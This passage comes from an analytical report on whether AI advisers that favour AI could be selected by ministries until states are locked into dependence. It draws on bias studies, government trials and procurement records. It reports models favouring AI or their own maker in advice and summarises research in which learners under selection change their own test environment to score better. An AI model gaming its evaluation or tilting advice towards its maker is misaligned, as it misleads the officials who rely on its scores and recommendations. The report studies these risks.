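Noise of this kind is common even in large public tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked whether two leaderboards had enough questions to give an 80 per cent chance, a conventional standard, of detecting gaps as small as the ones they displayed. One leaderboard had too few questions for 11 of 40 comparisons. The other had 12,032 questions, which was still too few for 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten. Published margins of error may hide the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition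 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. A ministry that runs a dozen exercises a year could distinguish advisers only if they differed much more than neighbours on a leaderboard do, though some of the advisers available to it may well differ that much.

Officials can reduce the noise by giving every adviser the same exercises, without running more of them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for a test of 164 programming questions and models that answer about half of them correctly. If each model's score is treated as coming from a separate set of questions, a gap between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between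 2 and 4 points.

More accurate scoring also strengthens selection, even if the score leaves out something important. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao show that when an evaluator has the wrong target, a system that tries more variants converges on the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. A ministry that tests its advisers carefully but ignores exit costs may therefore drift towards integration sooner than one that tests them badly.

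### Adding the exit cost

Suppose that keeping the AI system does harm worth 20 in total, and that leaving would avoid all of it. Going back to planning by hand costs 6 at first and 4 more with each year of use, as planners retire and offices convert their records. After three years the cost is 18, so the ministry still gains 2 by leaving. After four years it is 22, and the ministry does better to put up with the harm. From then on it is locked in, even though staying is the right decision each year. If officials discover the harm only in year 5, they are too late to gain by leaving.

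The difficulty of leaving an adviser could grow at an accelerating rate if it followed the pattern in the economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, where each adoption can make the next one more attractive.

Selection may contribute very little to this result. Suppose the exit cost rises each year in proportion to the average leaning, so that an average of 0.5 adds 4 a year. If the leaning rises as in the example with full carry-over, the exit cost after four years is about 23 with selection and 22 without it, and leaving stops being worthwhile in the same year. Selection has more effect when the exit cost builds up slowly. If it grew a tenth as fast, it would take 35 years to reach 20 without selection and 26 years with it. For a ministry that converts its records and loses its planners within a few years, ordinary integration would be enough to explain the result.

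The ministry's ability to plan without AI can also shrink because the AI rarely fails. In an appendix to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao consider people who can either keep the ability to work without AI, which slows their growth in normal times, or rely on AI and leave no descendants if it fails. Selection favours keeping a share of independence equal to the chance of failure divided by the proportion by which independence reduces growth. If AI has a 3 per cent chance of failing per generation and independence reduces growth by 30 per cent, the share is 10 per cent. If failures become ten times rarer, it falls to 1 per cent. This decline doesn't require anyone to decide to give up the fallback. The model describes inherited behaviour in human populations, so it applies to ministries only by analogy, but it suggests that a ministry with a more reliable AI system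 would keep less of its ability to plan without one.

### What the process needs, and what the model omits

The average leaning rises only if the covariance between success and leaning is positive and larger than the loss in leaning from one generation of advisers to the next. Lock-in also requires the burden of leaving to outgrow the harm of staying before officials act on that harm.

Noise and turnover together can almost stop the process. If officials try each adviser only once, and noise cuts the differences in success to a ninth, the selection term in the example falls from 0.02 to about 0.002. With successors that fall halfway back, the average leaning would settle at about 0.502. A ministry that tests this little and changes its products this thoroughly could still become dependent on AI, but selection among advisers would contribute almost nothing to that dependence.

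The model has officials follow a fixed rule, so it leaves out the foresight that might lead them to pay for a fallback. It also gives the AI systems no foresight, but Lo and Zhao point out that more capable systems might anticipate selection and deliberately adapt to it. Such systems might have intent, in which case the model would no longer describe the argument's central case.

The formulas also describe averages, which are a poor guide when there are only four advisers. Even if all four scored equally well, luck at successive renewals could leave all the work to the successors of a single adviser. If only one of the four favoured integration, that adviser would have a one-in-four chance of being the one whose successors remained. Distinguishing selection from this kind of luck would require records from many ministries.

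Some of the most important decisions may happen only once. If the defence ministry had connected all its depots under a single contract, on the advice of whichever system it was using that year, there would have been no series of renewals through which selection could act. The exit-cost calculation would still apply, but the odds rule and the Price equation would not.

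## Whether AI advisers differ in how much they favour AI

The argument's first premise is that AI advisers differ in how much they favour integration. No known study has tested this on advisers that ministries use, but researchers have measured something similar in commercial models, mostly by asking them about careers, study and investment.

### How often models recommend AI

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, study, careers and start-up ideas. They wrote 20 questions in five phrasings each, and every prompt asked for a list of five, such as the top five fields to study right now. None of the prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75 per cent of the 1,100 lists. It usually came first in those lists, with a mean rank of 1.23.

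How often the models named AI depended heavily on the subject. AI appeared in 99 per cent of the lists about study and about start-ups, but in 61 per cent of those about careers and 41 per cent of those about investments. On study and start-ups, nearly all the models named AI nearly every time. If a ministry's questions were like the ones on those two subjects, officials choosing between models would find almost no difference in how often they named AI.

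Across all 100 prompts, the models ranged from 57 to 86 per cent. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on salaries. It shows how much more each model overestimated the pay of AI jobs than the pay of similar jobs outside AI.

| Model | Lists that include AI (%) | Mean rank when included | Salary gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86 | 1.12 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85 | 1.06 | 7.4 |
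| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82 | 1.13 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81 | 1.41 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 81 | 1.16 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | 1.23 | 8.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73 | 1.45 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71 | 1.09 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 1.61 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 65 | 1.25 | 8.1 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57 | 1.04 | 5.0 |

Some of this spread could be chance. On a rough calculation, the 29-point gap between Granite and Gemma would be nearly five times its standard error if all 100 prompts were independent. But the five phrasings of each question are not independent. If the extra phrasings added no information, the gap would be only about twice its standard error. That is weak evidence of a real difference, because these two models were picked out as the highest and lowest of 11. The models between 79 and 82 per cent are indistinguishable.

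Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because showing bias would require knowing what share of the lists ought to include AI, and nobody knows that. If AI is one of the five best fields to study, a model that always lists it is giving good advice, and Granite's answers may be the mistaken ones.

### Estimates with a right answer

Models' salary estimates can be checked against real wages, because American employers who want to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas have to report the wage. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked 11 models to estimate the pay for each. The estimates were on average 11.0 per cent too high for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent too high for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Every model showed a gap in this direction. It was 18.9 points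 for DeepSeek and between 4.6 and 8.8 points for the other ten.

To test how much the job title mattered, the researchers took 495 matched pairs and gave the models each job's details twice, once with its own title and once with its partner's. The AI title raised the models' pay estimates by about 10 per cent. The AI jobs in these pairs did pay slightly more, but the models' increase exceeded the real difference by about 7 per cent. The swap replaced the whole title, so it does not show the effect of the word "AI" alone.

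The models also estimated how many degrees and other awards American colleges had granted in AI programmes and in comparable computing programmes. They had the previous year's figure where one existed. They overestimated awards in the AI programmes about 28 per cent more than in the others. That figure needs some care because about a third of the 608 yearly totals were zero, so the researchers added one to every estimate and every true count before dividing the estimate by the count. An estimate of two degrees where the college awarded none therefore counts as three times too high.

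A model that favours AI on one measure may not favour it on another. DeepSeek has by far the largest salary gap but names AI less often than average, while Gemma names AI most often and has a smaller salary gap than average. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.1, which is practically none. An official therefore could not infer from a model's record on career advice how it would advise on depots. To apply the Price equation to a ministry, one would have to measure how much each model leans towards AI when answering the questions that the ministry asks.

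Leanings may also change from one release to the next. In an earlier version of the paper, based on tests run between November 2025 and January 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast included AI in about 97 per cent of its lists, the most of the four proprietary models. In the revised version, Grok 4.3 included it in 65 per cent, the fewest of the four. The lead of proprietary models over open-weight models, which anyone can download, shrank from 13 points to about 4. The two versions tested different products and may have coded the answers differently. Still, a ministry that stayed with one vendor could not count on getting the same leaning after an update, which is a problem for the carry-over premise.

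### Trust in algorithms and in AI-written text

Recommending that a machine take over an official's task is very different from naming AI as a good career. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) came closer to testing such recommendations in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight trusted the expert more on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B).

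The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Most of the models tended to choose the algorithm, often even when its record was clearly worse. So the same model could appear to distrust algorithms or to favour them too much, depending on how the researchers asked.

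When they repeated the study in January 2026 with six newer models, the difference in average ratings had almost disappeared, and all six rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would explain. The bets had become much more accurate and now favoured the algorithm only weakly. This is mildly reassuring for a ministry, because an adviser that sees a good track record for each option may follow it. Any leaning would then matter mostly where no such record exists.

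An adviser could also favour AI indirectly, by preferring proposals that an AI system wrote. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's advertisements between 53 per cent of the time (a small Qwen model) and 96 per cent of the time (Mixtral 8x22B), while human research assistants chose them 28 per cent of the time. With abstracts of scientific papers, the models' preference was weaker and the assistants also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so the models may just have been responding to better writing.

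This early work tested models that vendors have since replaced, and its human comparison was small. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first. In the product test, GPT-4 did so 75 per cent of the time and Llama 3 70B 83 per cent. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from creating a false preference but can make a real one look smaller. A model that picked the first text in 80 per cent of cases regardless of who wrote it, and the AI text in 90 per cent of the rest, would pick the AI text only 58 per cent of the time overall. Favouring AI-written proposals is also not the same as giving pro-integration advice, since an AI system can draft a proposal to hire more drivers.

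Some models favour one company more than AI in general. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and varied which company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes them. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking. If a ministry's AI adviser favoured its own maker, it would push the ministry towards dependence on one system, and the bias might even count against AI from other vendors.

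Officials who check only an AI adviser's accuracy could miss a strong leaning in its recommendations. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations and then, in separate conversations, asked which ones a user should give to. The advice followed the rankings almost perfectly (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), though the researchers had told the models that the choice of recipient was subjective, which may have invited them to follow their own preferences. When the models answered reading questions to win money for a recipient, two did slightly better for those they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no difference. On longer tasks, the researchers found no effect.

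### Where the tendency could come from

A model can learn to favour AI in its recommendations, plausibly from its training text, without having any stake in AI's spread. For the earlier version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the internal representations of 14 academic fields in 12 open-weight models. On average, "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest field to phrases such as "the leading academic discipline", but also to "the most disappointing academic discipline". The models may therefore mention AI so often because they associate it with any talk about academic fields, good or bad. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and similarity of this kind is a crude guide to meaning.

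The date of a model's training text may also affect how much it favours AI. Unless it can search for news, a model asked about the best investments "right now" answers from text written before its release. If that text dates from a boom in AI investment, the model may keep recommending AI after the boom has ended, and two advisers could differ just because one vendor stopped collecting data a year earlier. Bo and colleagues suggest that newer models may rate algorithms more highly partly because the public has grown to like AI more and training text reflects this, but they could not establish the cause.

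No known study has followed the tendency to recommend AI through the stages of training, but *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) does this for brands. It compares models' answers when a user asks them to name a brand with their answers when asked to recommend one. The word "recommend" shifted the odds towards different brands even in base models, which have learned only to predict text. In all three training pipelines examined, the shift then grew during preference tuning, when a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. For half of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3, its makers marked an answer from the larger model Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model, without having anyone judge the two. This can pass on the larger model's habits along with its competence. If a tendency to recommend AI is passed on in the same way, it could spread from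 one vendor's model to another vendor's product without anyone choosing it.

Later training can also make advice less varied. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that such training made models almost 50 times more likely to bring up renewable energy as an answer to climate change, while nuclear power and social or economic reforms became less prominent. If several vendors' training narrowed planning advice to the same kind of software, their advisers would become more alike, weakening the premise that advisers differ in how much they favour AI.

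Users' expectations may also contribute. In the earlier version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues suggested that people rate answers as more helpful when they present AI as a safe, modern choice, and that vendors' training then rewards such answers. This was meant to explain why proprietary models favoured AI more than open-weight ones did, but most of that difference had gone by the revised version. Trabelsi and colleagues also report that superlatives and the phrase "right now" make models more likely to recommend AI. All 100 of their prompts combined a superlative with "right now" or a similar phrase, so plainer questions would probably have produced a figure below 75 per cent.

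Vendors can also change a model's leaning through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. In one test, Betley and colleagues told models that a numerical estimate would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause, and many models gave estimates that favoured the good one. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product often greatly reduced this bias in Claude models. Two advisers built on the same model could therefore lean differently if their vendors give them different system prompts.

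None of these causes involves intent, but the experiments do not rule out intent. Betley and colleagues attribute the tilt towards Anthropic to the models' values, which they infer from behaviour. The argument holds only if at least some of the variation comes from habits that do not stem from such values, and the known causes make this likely.

### Advice to ministries and commanders

Models differ on some questions of defence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on the crisis scenarios, but no pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons.

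The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Officials can choose an adviser for its average tendency, but not for a particular recommendation, because it may give a different one the next day.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) likewise reports that models differ in how readily they recommend force or intervention, and that their advice depends on the country they are advising. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) covers legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in military decisions. No known benchmark, including these two, tests whether an adviser to a ministry or a commander tends to recommend more AI. The variation premise therefore rests on two separate findings: models differ in how much they favour AI when private users ask about careers and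 investments, and they differ in their defence advice about the use of force.

### A paired-question test

Researchers could close this gap with cases in which only the AI label changes, much as Trabelsi and colleagues swapped job titles. Suppose a ministry wants to cut the time it needs to move a brigade from ten days to seven. One option costs £4 million and takes a year to set up, and the other costs £5 million and takes fourteen months. In one version, the cheaper option is an AI planning system and the more expensive one is a team of extra planners. The other version swaps the labels but keeps the figures the same. Each adviser answers both versions in separate sessions.

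An adviser that ignored the labels would recommend AI in half of its answers, however well it compared figures. Suppose one adviser recommends the AI option 90 per cent of the time when it has the better figures and 30 per cent of the time when it has the worse ones. Its average is 60 per cent, which is a leaning of 10 points towards AI. A rival that scores 95 and 5 per cent averages 50 and has no leaning. The first adviser's leaning might be justified, for example if ministries struggle to recruit planners on schedule, but selection can act on it either way.

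Testers would also need a version of the test in which the option is ordinary software, to separate a preference for AI from a preference for new technology. They should also vary what they call the AI option, because Bo and colleagues found that models trusted an "expert algorithm" more than an "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" less.

Officers do not usually ask an adviser to choose between two options, so the test should also include open questions about the same cases. Graders who did not know which adviser wrote each answer would count the recommendations that gave AI more tasks, data or decisions. The questions should avoid words like "best" and "right now".

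Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every prompt, shuffling the order of the options, changing the country and analysing each kind of decision separately. All of these steps apply here. About 200 cases, each in both versions, would give at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 10 points between two advisers. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take four times as many. Repeating the same 20 cases many times would not be a substitute, because an adviser might answer those cases differently from others.

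The test should use the product officials have, including its system prompt and data connections, rather than the bare model. If a ministry's advisers differed in how much they favoured AI, and ranked in roughly the same order on a fresh set of cases, the variation premise would hold for that ministry. Repeating the test on each vendor's next release would also give a first estimate of carry-over.

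## Why advice that favours AI may score well

Differences between advisers build up only if officials' scores reward them. Suppose one of the ministry's four advisers recommends more AI than its rivals do and scores higher. This could happen for four reasons. The advice may be right. AI may work better in an office where AI already keeps the records and carries out the orders. The score may count what AI improves, such as speed and cost, but leave out what it erodes, such as staff skills. Or the advice may change the office in ways that make the adviser's later tasks easier.

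Here, advice is "right" if the ministry can expect to be better off for following it, after counting every cost, including the exit cost. Any dependence that resulted from right advice alone would be worth having. The other three reasons can raise a score whether or not the ministry is better off, so only they can mislead a state.

### Advice that is right

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag child maintenance cases where payments may soon break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps another 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the work time of 49 full-time employees, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. If those estimates are sound, an adviser that recommended the model would deserve a higher score.

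Whether the advice stays right depends partly on what the department does with the staff time the model saves. If it moves the staff to harder cases, it could switch the model off and lose only the early warnings. If it cuts 49 posts, it would have to hire and train people before it could go back to working without the model.

### Advice that works better with more AI around it

The ministry's connected stock records are one example, since they improved the next year's plans. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) reports a similar lesson from practice. The department moved from a general chat tool to tools for particular jobs, such as checking submissions to ministers, and concluded that the most valuable tools suit a specific professional context and connect to departmental systems. It also wanted them to support human expertise rather than replace it.

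Connecting government systems to AI often helps, but it can also distort later comparisons between AI and human planners. Suppose the planners' plans score 70 and the AI's score 72. The ministry then converts its records to a format made for software. The AI's score rises to 80, while the planners, who now have to request extracts, fall to 60. The AI's lead has grown by 18 points, but 10 of those come from the planners doing worse. An official who looks only at the gap would overestimate how much the AI has improved and might give it more work. The ministry gets better plans while the software runs, with a score of 80 rather than the planners' original 70, but during an outage it has to rely on planners who now score 60.

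### What the score leaves out

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI tools and human staff worked on the same planning problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that in the second experiment the staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate about 400 times as high. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

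Someone has to find those errors. If an officer needed two minutes to check each AI plan, generating and checking ten plans would take just over 20 minutes, and the AI's speed advantage per plan would shrink from 400-fold to less than fourfold. A score based only on plans per minute would leave out the checking time.

Staff skills and the ability to stop using an AI tool are harder to score than speed or errors. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) measured task efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work. None of these measures shows whether staff could still do the work as well without Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, although some users worried about becoming dependent on it. When they first heard of the tool, 50 per cent of users had been extremely interested in getting a licence, and 77 per cent were later extremely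 interested in keeping it. The increase probably reflects a useful product, but the figure would also rise if people had started to find the work harder without Copilot, and the survey could not separate the two explanations.

Leaving a harm out of the score favours pro-integration advice only if that advice causes more of the harm than the alternatives do. Suppose that training two more planners would add 3 points to this year's score. Automating their work would add 5, but it would also do 4 points' worth of uncounted harm by weakening the ministry's ability to plan by hand. Automation would score higher, 5 to 3, although training would come out ahead, 3 to 1, if that harm were counted.

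### Advice that changes the test

Suppose a brigade's AI adviser recommends closing a dozen small depots, where stock levels are erratic, and moving everything to three large ones. Its plans work better in the next year's exercises because three depots are easier to plan for. But the adviser is no better at planning, and the brigade has fewer depots to draw supplies from if an enemy destroys one.

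*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration that selection can favour this kind of shortcut. In its simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step, but removes all the unavoidable error on the other number at the next.

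Programs that learned in the ordinary way, by adjusting to reduce error at each step, almost never made the wrong forecast. Doing so raises error at once and lowers it only later, when training no longer links the benefit to its cause. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that acts on a population of learners. At regular intervals it replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and slightly varied their training settings. The performance measure was still prediction error, but large populations now often learned to make the wrong forecast. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to benefit from the wrong forecast, and frequent replacement gives that behaviour more chances to spread.

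A second test used a game that each learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, but its training counts only the current round. It should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary learners rarely did. With the outer loop, large populations often cooperated. Each learner was a single number that set how often it cooperated, so it could not have planned this behaviour, which looks like investment but came from selection alone.

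This happened even when the outer loop replaced learners after every step and so never looked further ahead than they did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, and is benefiting from that earlier cooperation when the learners are ranked. Similarly, officials in the ministry who judge advisers only on this year's results could still give an advantage to one whose advice reshaped the office last year.

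Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop. This happened only under starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to make it possible.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they called context swapping. They rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive collected the benefit of an investment. In both simple tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary learners, except when populations were small and replacement was very frequent. With ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

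Rotation failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what people wanted or by ending up with people who were easier to predict. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners, replacing the least accurate every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with this outer loop, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Learners under the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate learners without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below.

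Rotating the learners did not noticeably slow or limit these changes. Krueger and colleagues think rotation is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become less alike over time, so what works in one may not work in another. Government offices also differ, so the recommender result is the better guide to what rotation would do there.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

Much of the later research is called performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence their own outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey from 2026, gives the example of an election forecast that leads people to change their votes. Researchers look for models that are performatively stable, which fit the conditions their own use has created, or performatively optimal, which means no other model would have a lower error once its own effects were counted. Neither property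 makes a model good for the people it affects. For example, a planning system could have the lowest possible error because every depot that was hard to predict had been closed on its advice.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. If an adviser forecasts that a brigade will need ten days to move, and officers book ten days of transport, the move may well take ten days. The forecast would then be accurate, though seven days might have been possible. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of good advice when officials act on the forecasts.

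*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating a model on how strongly it can change its environment and how severe the changes would be. An office chatbot that summarises emails would rate low on both, while a system whose recommendations decide where an army stores its supplies would rate high.

### From learners to advisers

Like the experiments, the ministry's position has two layers. Vendors train an adviser to do well on each task, and officials then keep the advisers with the best results. Converting the depots' records might disrupt planning for a year but improve it afterwards, much as the wrong forecast did in the prediction test. An adviser that happened to recommend the conversion could do better at later renewals, even if nobody had trained it to look beyond the current task.

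But the ministry has only four advisers and eight renewals, while the populations in the game had up to 1,000 learners, and small populations with slow replacement did not produce the effect. The outer loop also made exact copies, whereas vendors imitate a rival's product loosely. In the simple tests the task never changed, so an investment always proved useful later. A ministry may plan troop movements one year and flood relief the next, or give the improved depots to another adviser. Officials can also read a recommendation and reject it, which nothing in the experiments could do.

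However, the wrong forecast helped for only one step, while a depot stays converted for years, so the adviser that proposed the conversion could benefit at several renewals. Vendors' training on user ratings is also closer to the experiment, because selection is much stronger there than in the renewals. The experiments show that a shortcut can spread without intent and without any change in the measure, but not how often this happens among advisers to governments.

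### Trials in government and the armed forces

Premise 2 would be doubtful if using AI usually made measured results worse. Trial results are mixed. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences that the department issued for the last three months of 2024. Of the staff who answered, 72 per cent were satisfied. In their diaries, staff estimated that Copilot saved 1.3 hours each time they drafted a document but added 0.6 hours each time they scheduled something.

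The estimated time savings depended on what the evaluators counted. Generating an image with Copilot appeared to save 1.5 hours. But nobody used some of the images, and staff made others only because they had Copilot. When the evaluators counted these images as extra work, the saving became a loss of half an hour.

The evaluators also watched some staff do set tasks with Copilot and others do them without it. Times are in minutes and seconds, and accuracy is scored from 1 to 5.

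| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only six users and five non-users took part in these sessions, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the tool. Still, the result for data analysis contradicts the diaries, in which staff estimated that Copilot saved them 0.6 hours per task. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although looking for it was not one of their main aims.

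The department later tested its own tool, Redbox, and published the evaluation in September 2026. The results were again mixed, as research took less time but data analysis took more, according to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*.

Other British trials were more favourable. The Department for Work and Pensions compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 other staff and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This is better evidence than a survey of users alone, but the licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, and every outcome was self-reported. A trial of coding assistants found a saving of 56 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. In another test, two teams reviewed the evidence on a policy question. The review took 90.5 hours with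 AI and 117.75 without it, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025).

The strongest military result comes from the third DASH experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the plans from the best AI tools were viable, against 48 per cent of those from human staff, who took about 19 minutes. The article's 97 per cent figure is not an average across all the tools. The simulation did not fully include weather, which organisers added by hand, so the result may provide little evidence about errors like the one Claude described.

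The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as human staff in the second experiment. This does not necessarily conflict with Claude's warning. If human staff also produced many unworkable plans, as they did in the third experiment, the software could match them and still need close checking.

### Whether poor results would count against the advice

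These trials compare work done with and without AI, but none compares advice. To test directly whether advice that favours AI scores better, a ministry could randomly assign ten of twenty similar offices to follow an adviser's pro-integration recommendation and the other ten to follow the adviser's best alternative. If the first group scored higher a year later, the ministry could investigate why. Repeating the previous year's exercises would show whether the task had become easier, and a day with the software switched off would show whether staff had lost skills. Trying the recommendation in offices with little other AI would show how much the gain depended on earlier integration.

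Where AI makes a measured result worse, an adviser that recommends it should lose influence, and the covariance between advisers' success and their leaning towards AI could turn negative. How an adviser scores depends heavily on the measure. Advice to use Copilot for data analysis would have scored well with officials who relied on the diaries and badly with those who relied on the observed sessions.

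Careful scoring would favour an adviser that could tell which tasks AI helps with over both an enthusiast and a sceptic. In the observed sessions, the best advice would have been to use Copilot for summaries but not for spreadsheets. The tools in the British trials date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since, so such an adviser would probably recommend more AI now than it would have then. Much of that advice would be right on what the score measures, but the costs of leaving, which it doesn't count, would still build up.

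Poor results can also lead to more integration. If an AI tool disappoints because it cannot see the department's data, officials may respond by connecting the data, and the adviser that recommended the tool may keep its standing. Officials may also have little reason to dwell on the disappointment. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report on digital government by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warns that optimistic projections, such as a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings, encourage a belief that the government will reward over-optimism rather than achievement and honesty. The committee was not writing about AI advisers, but where officials hold that belief, a disappointing trial may do little to lower the score of an adviser that recommends more AI.

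## How governments choose, expand and drop AI systems

Advice that favours AI spreads only if somebody uses its score to choose between advisers. In the invented ministry, the same officials compared the same four advisers every year. Real governments divide the choice among buyers, pilot teams, budget holders and users, who consider different things and choose at different intervals. Competition with other states also affects which systems a government keeps.

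### Procurement offices

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, began offering leading AI products for almost nothing through its OneGov programme. An agency could buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1 a year and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. In September the GSA added xAI's Grok at 42 cents for 18 months (GSA, 2025).

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they used the tools. Garland, a procurement lawyer, points out that it is slightly more than the estimated size of the whole federal workforce. OpenAI said it had over one million users, including those in state and local government.

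Grok cost only 58 cents less than ChatGPT, so price could hardly decide which product an agency chose. The low prices mattered more to companies that could not afford to match them. One small supplier, Ask Sage, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the $1 ChatGPT offer risked "an impermissible vendor lock-in scenario" and would harm later competition. GAO dismissed the protest in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) because GSA had modified an existing contract, and GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts. It added that Ask Sage had no standing to argue that the change went beyond the original contract, because the company was only a supplier to the reseller that held the contract. A complaint about Anthropic's offer also failed on jurisdiction and standing, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025), so GAO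 did not rule in either case on whether the offers create lock-in.

Some agencies acquired AI they had not asked for. GAO (2026) found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Such an agency has no stated need to judge the product against. In Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are prioritizing flexibility and cost savings in AI purchases* (2026), a GSA official said agencies wanted choice, flexibility and significant discounts from AI purchases. The official did not list accuracy, but may have taken it for granted.

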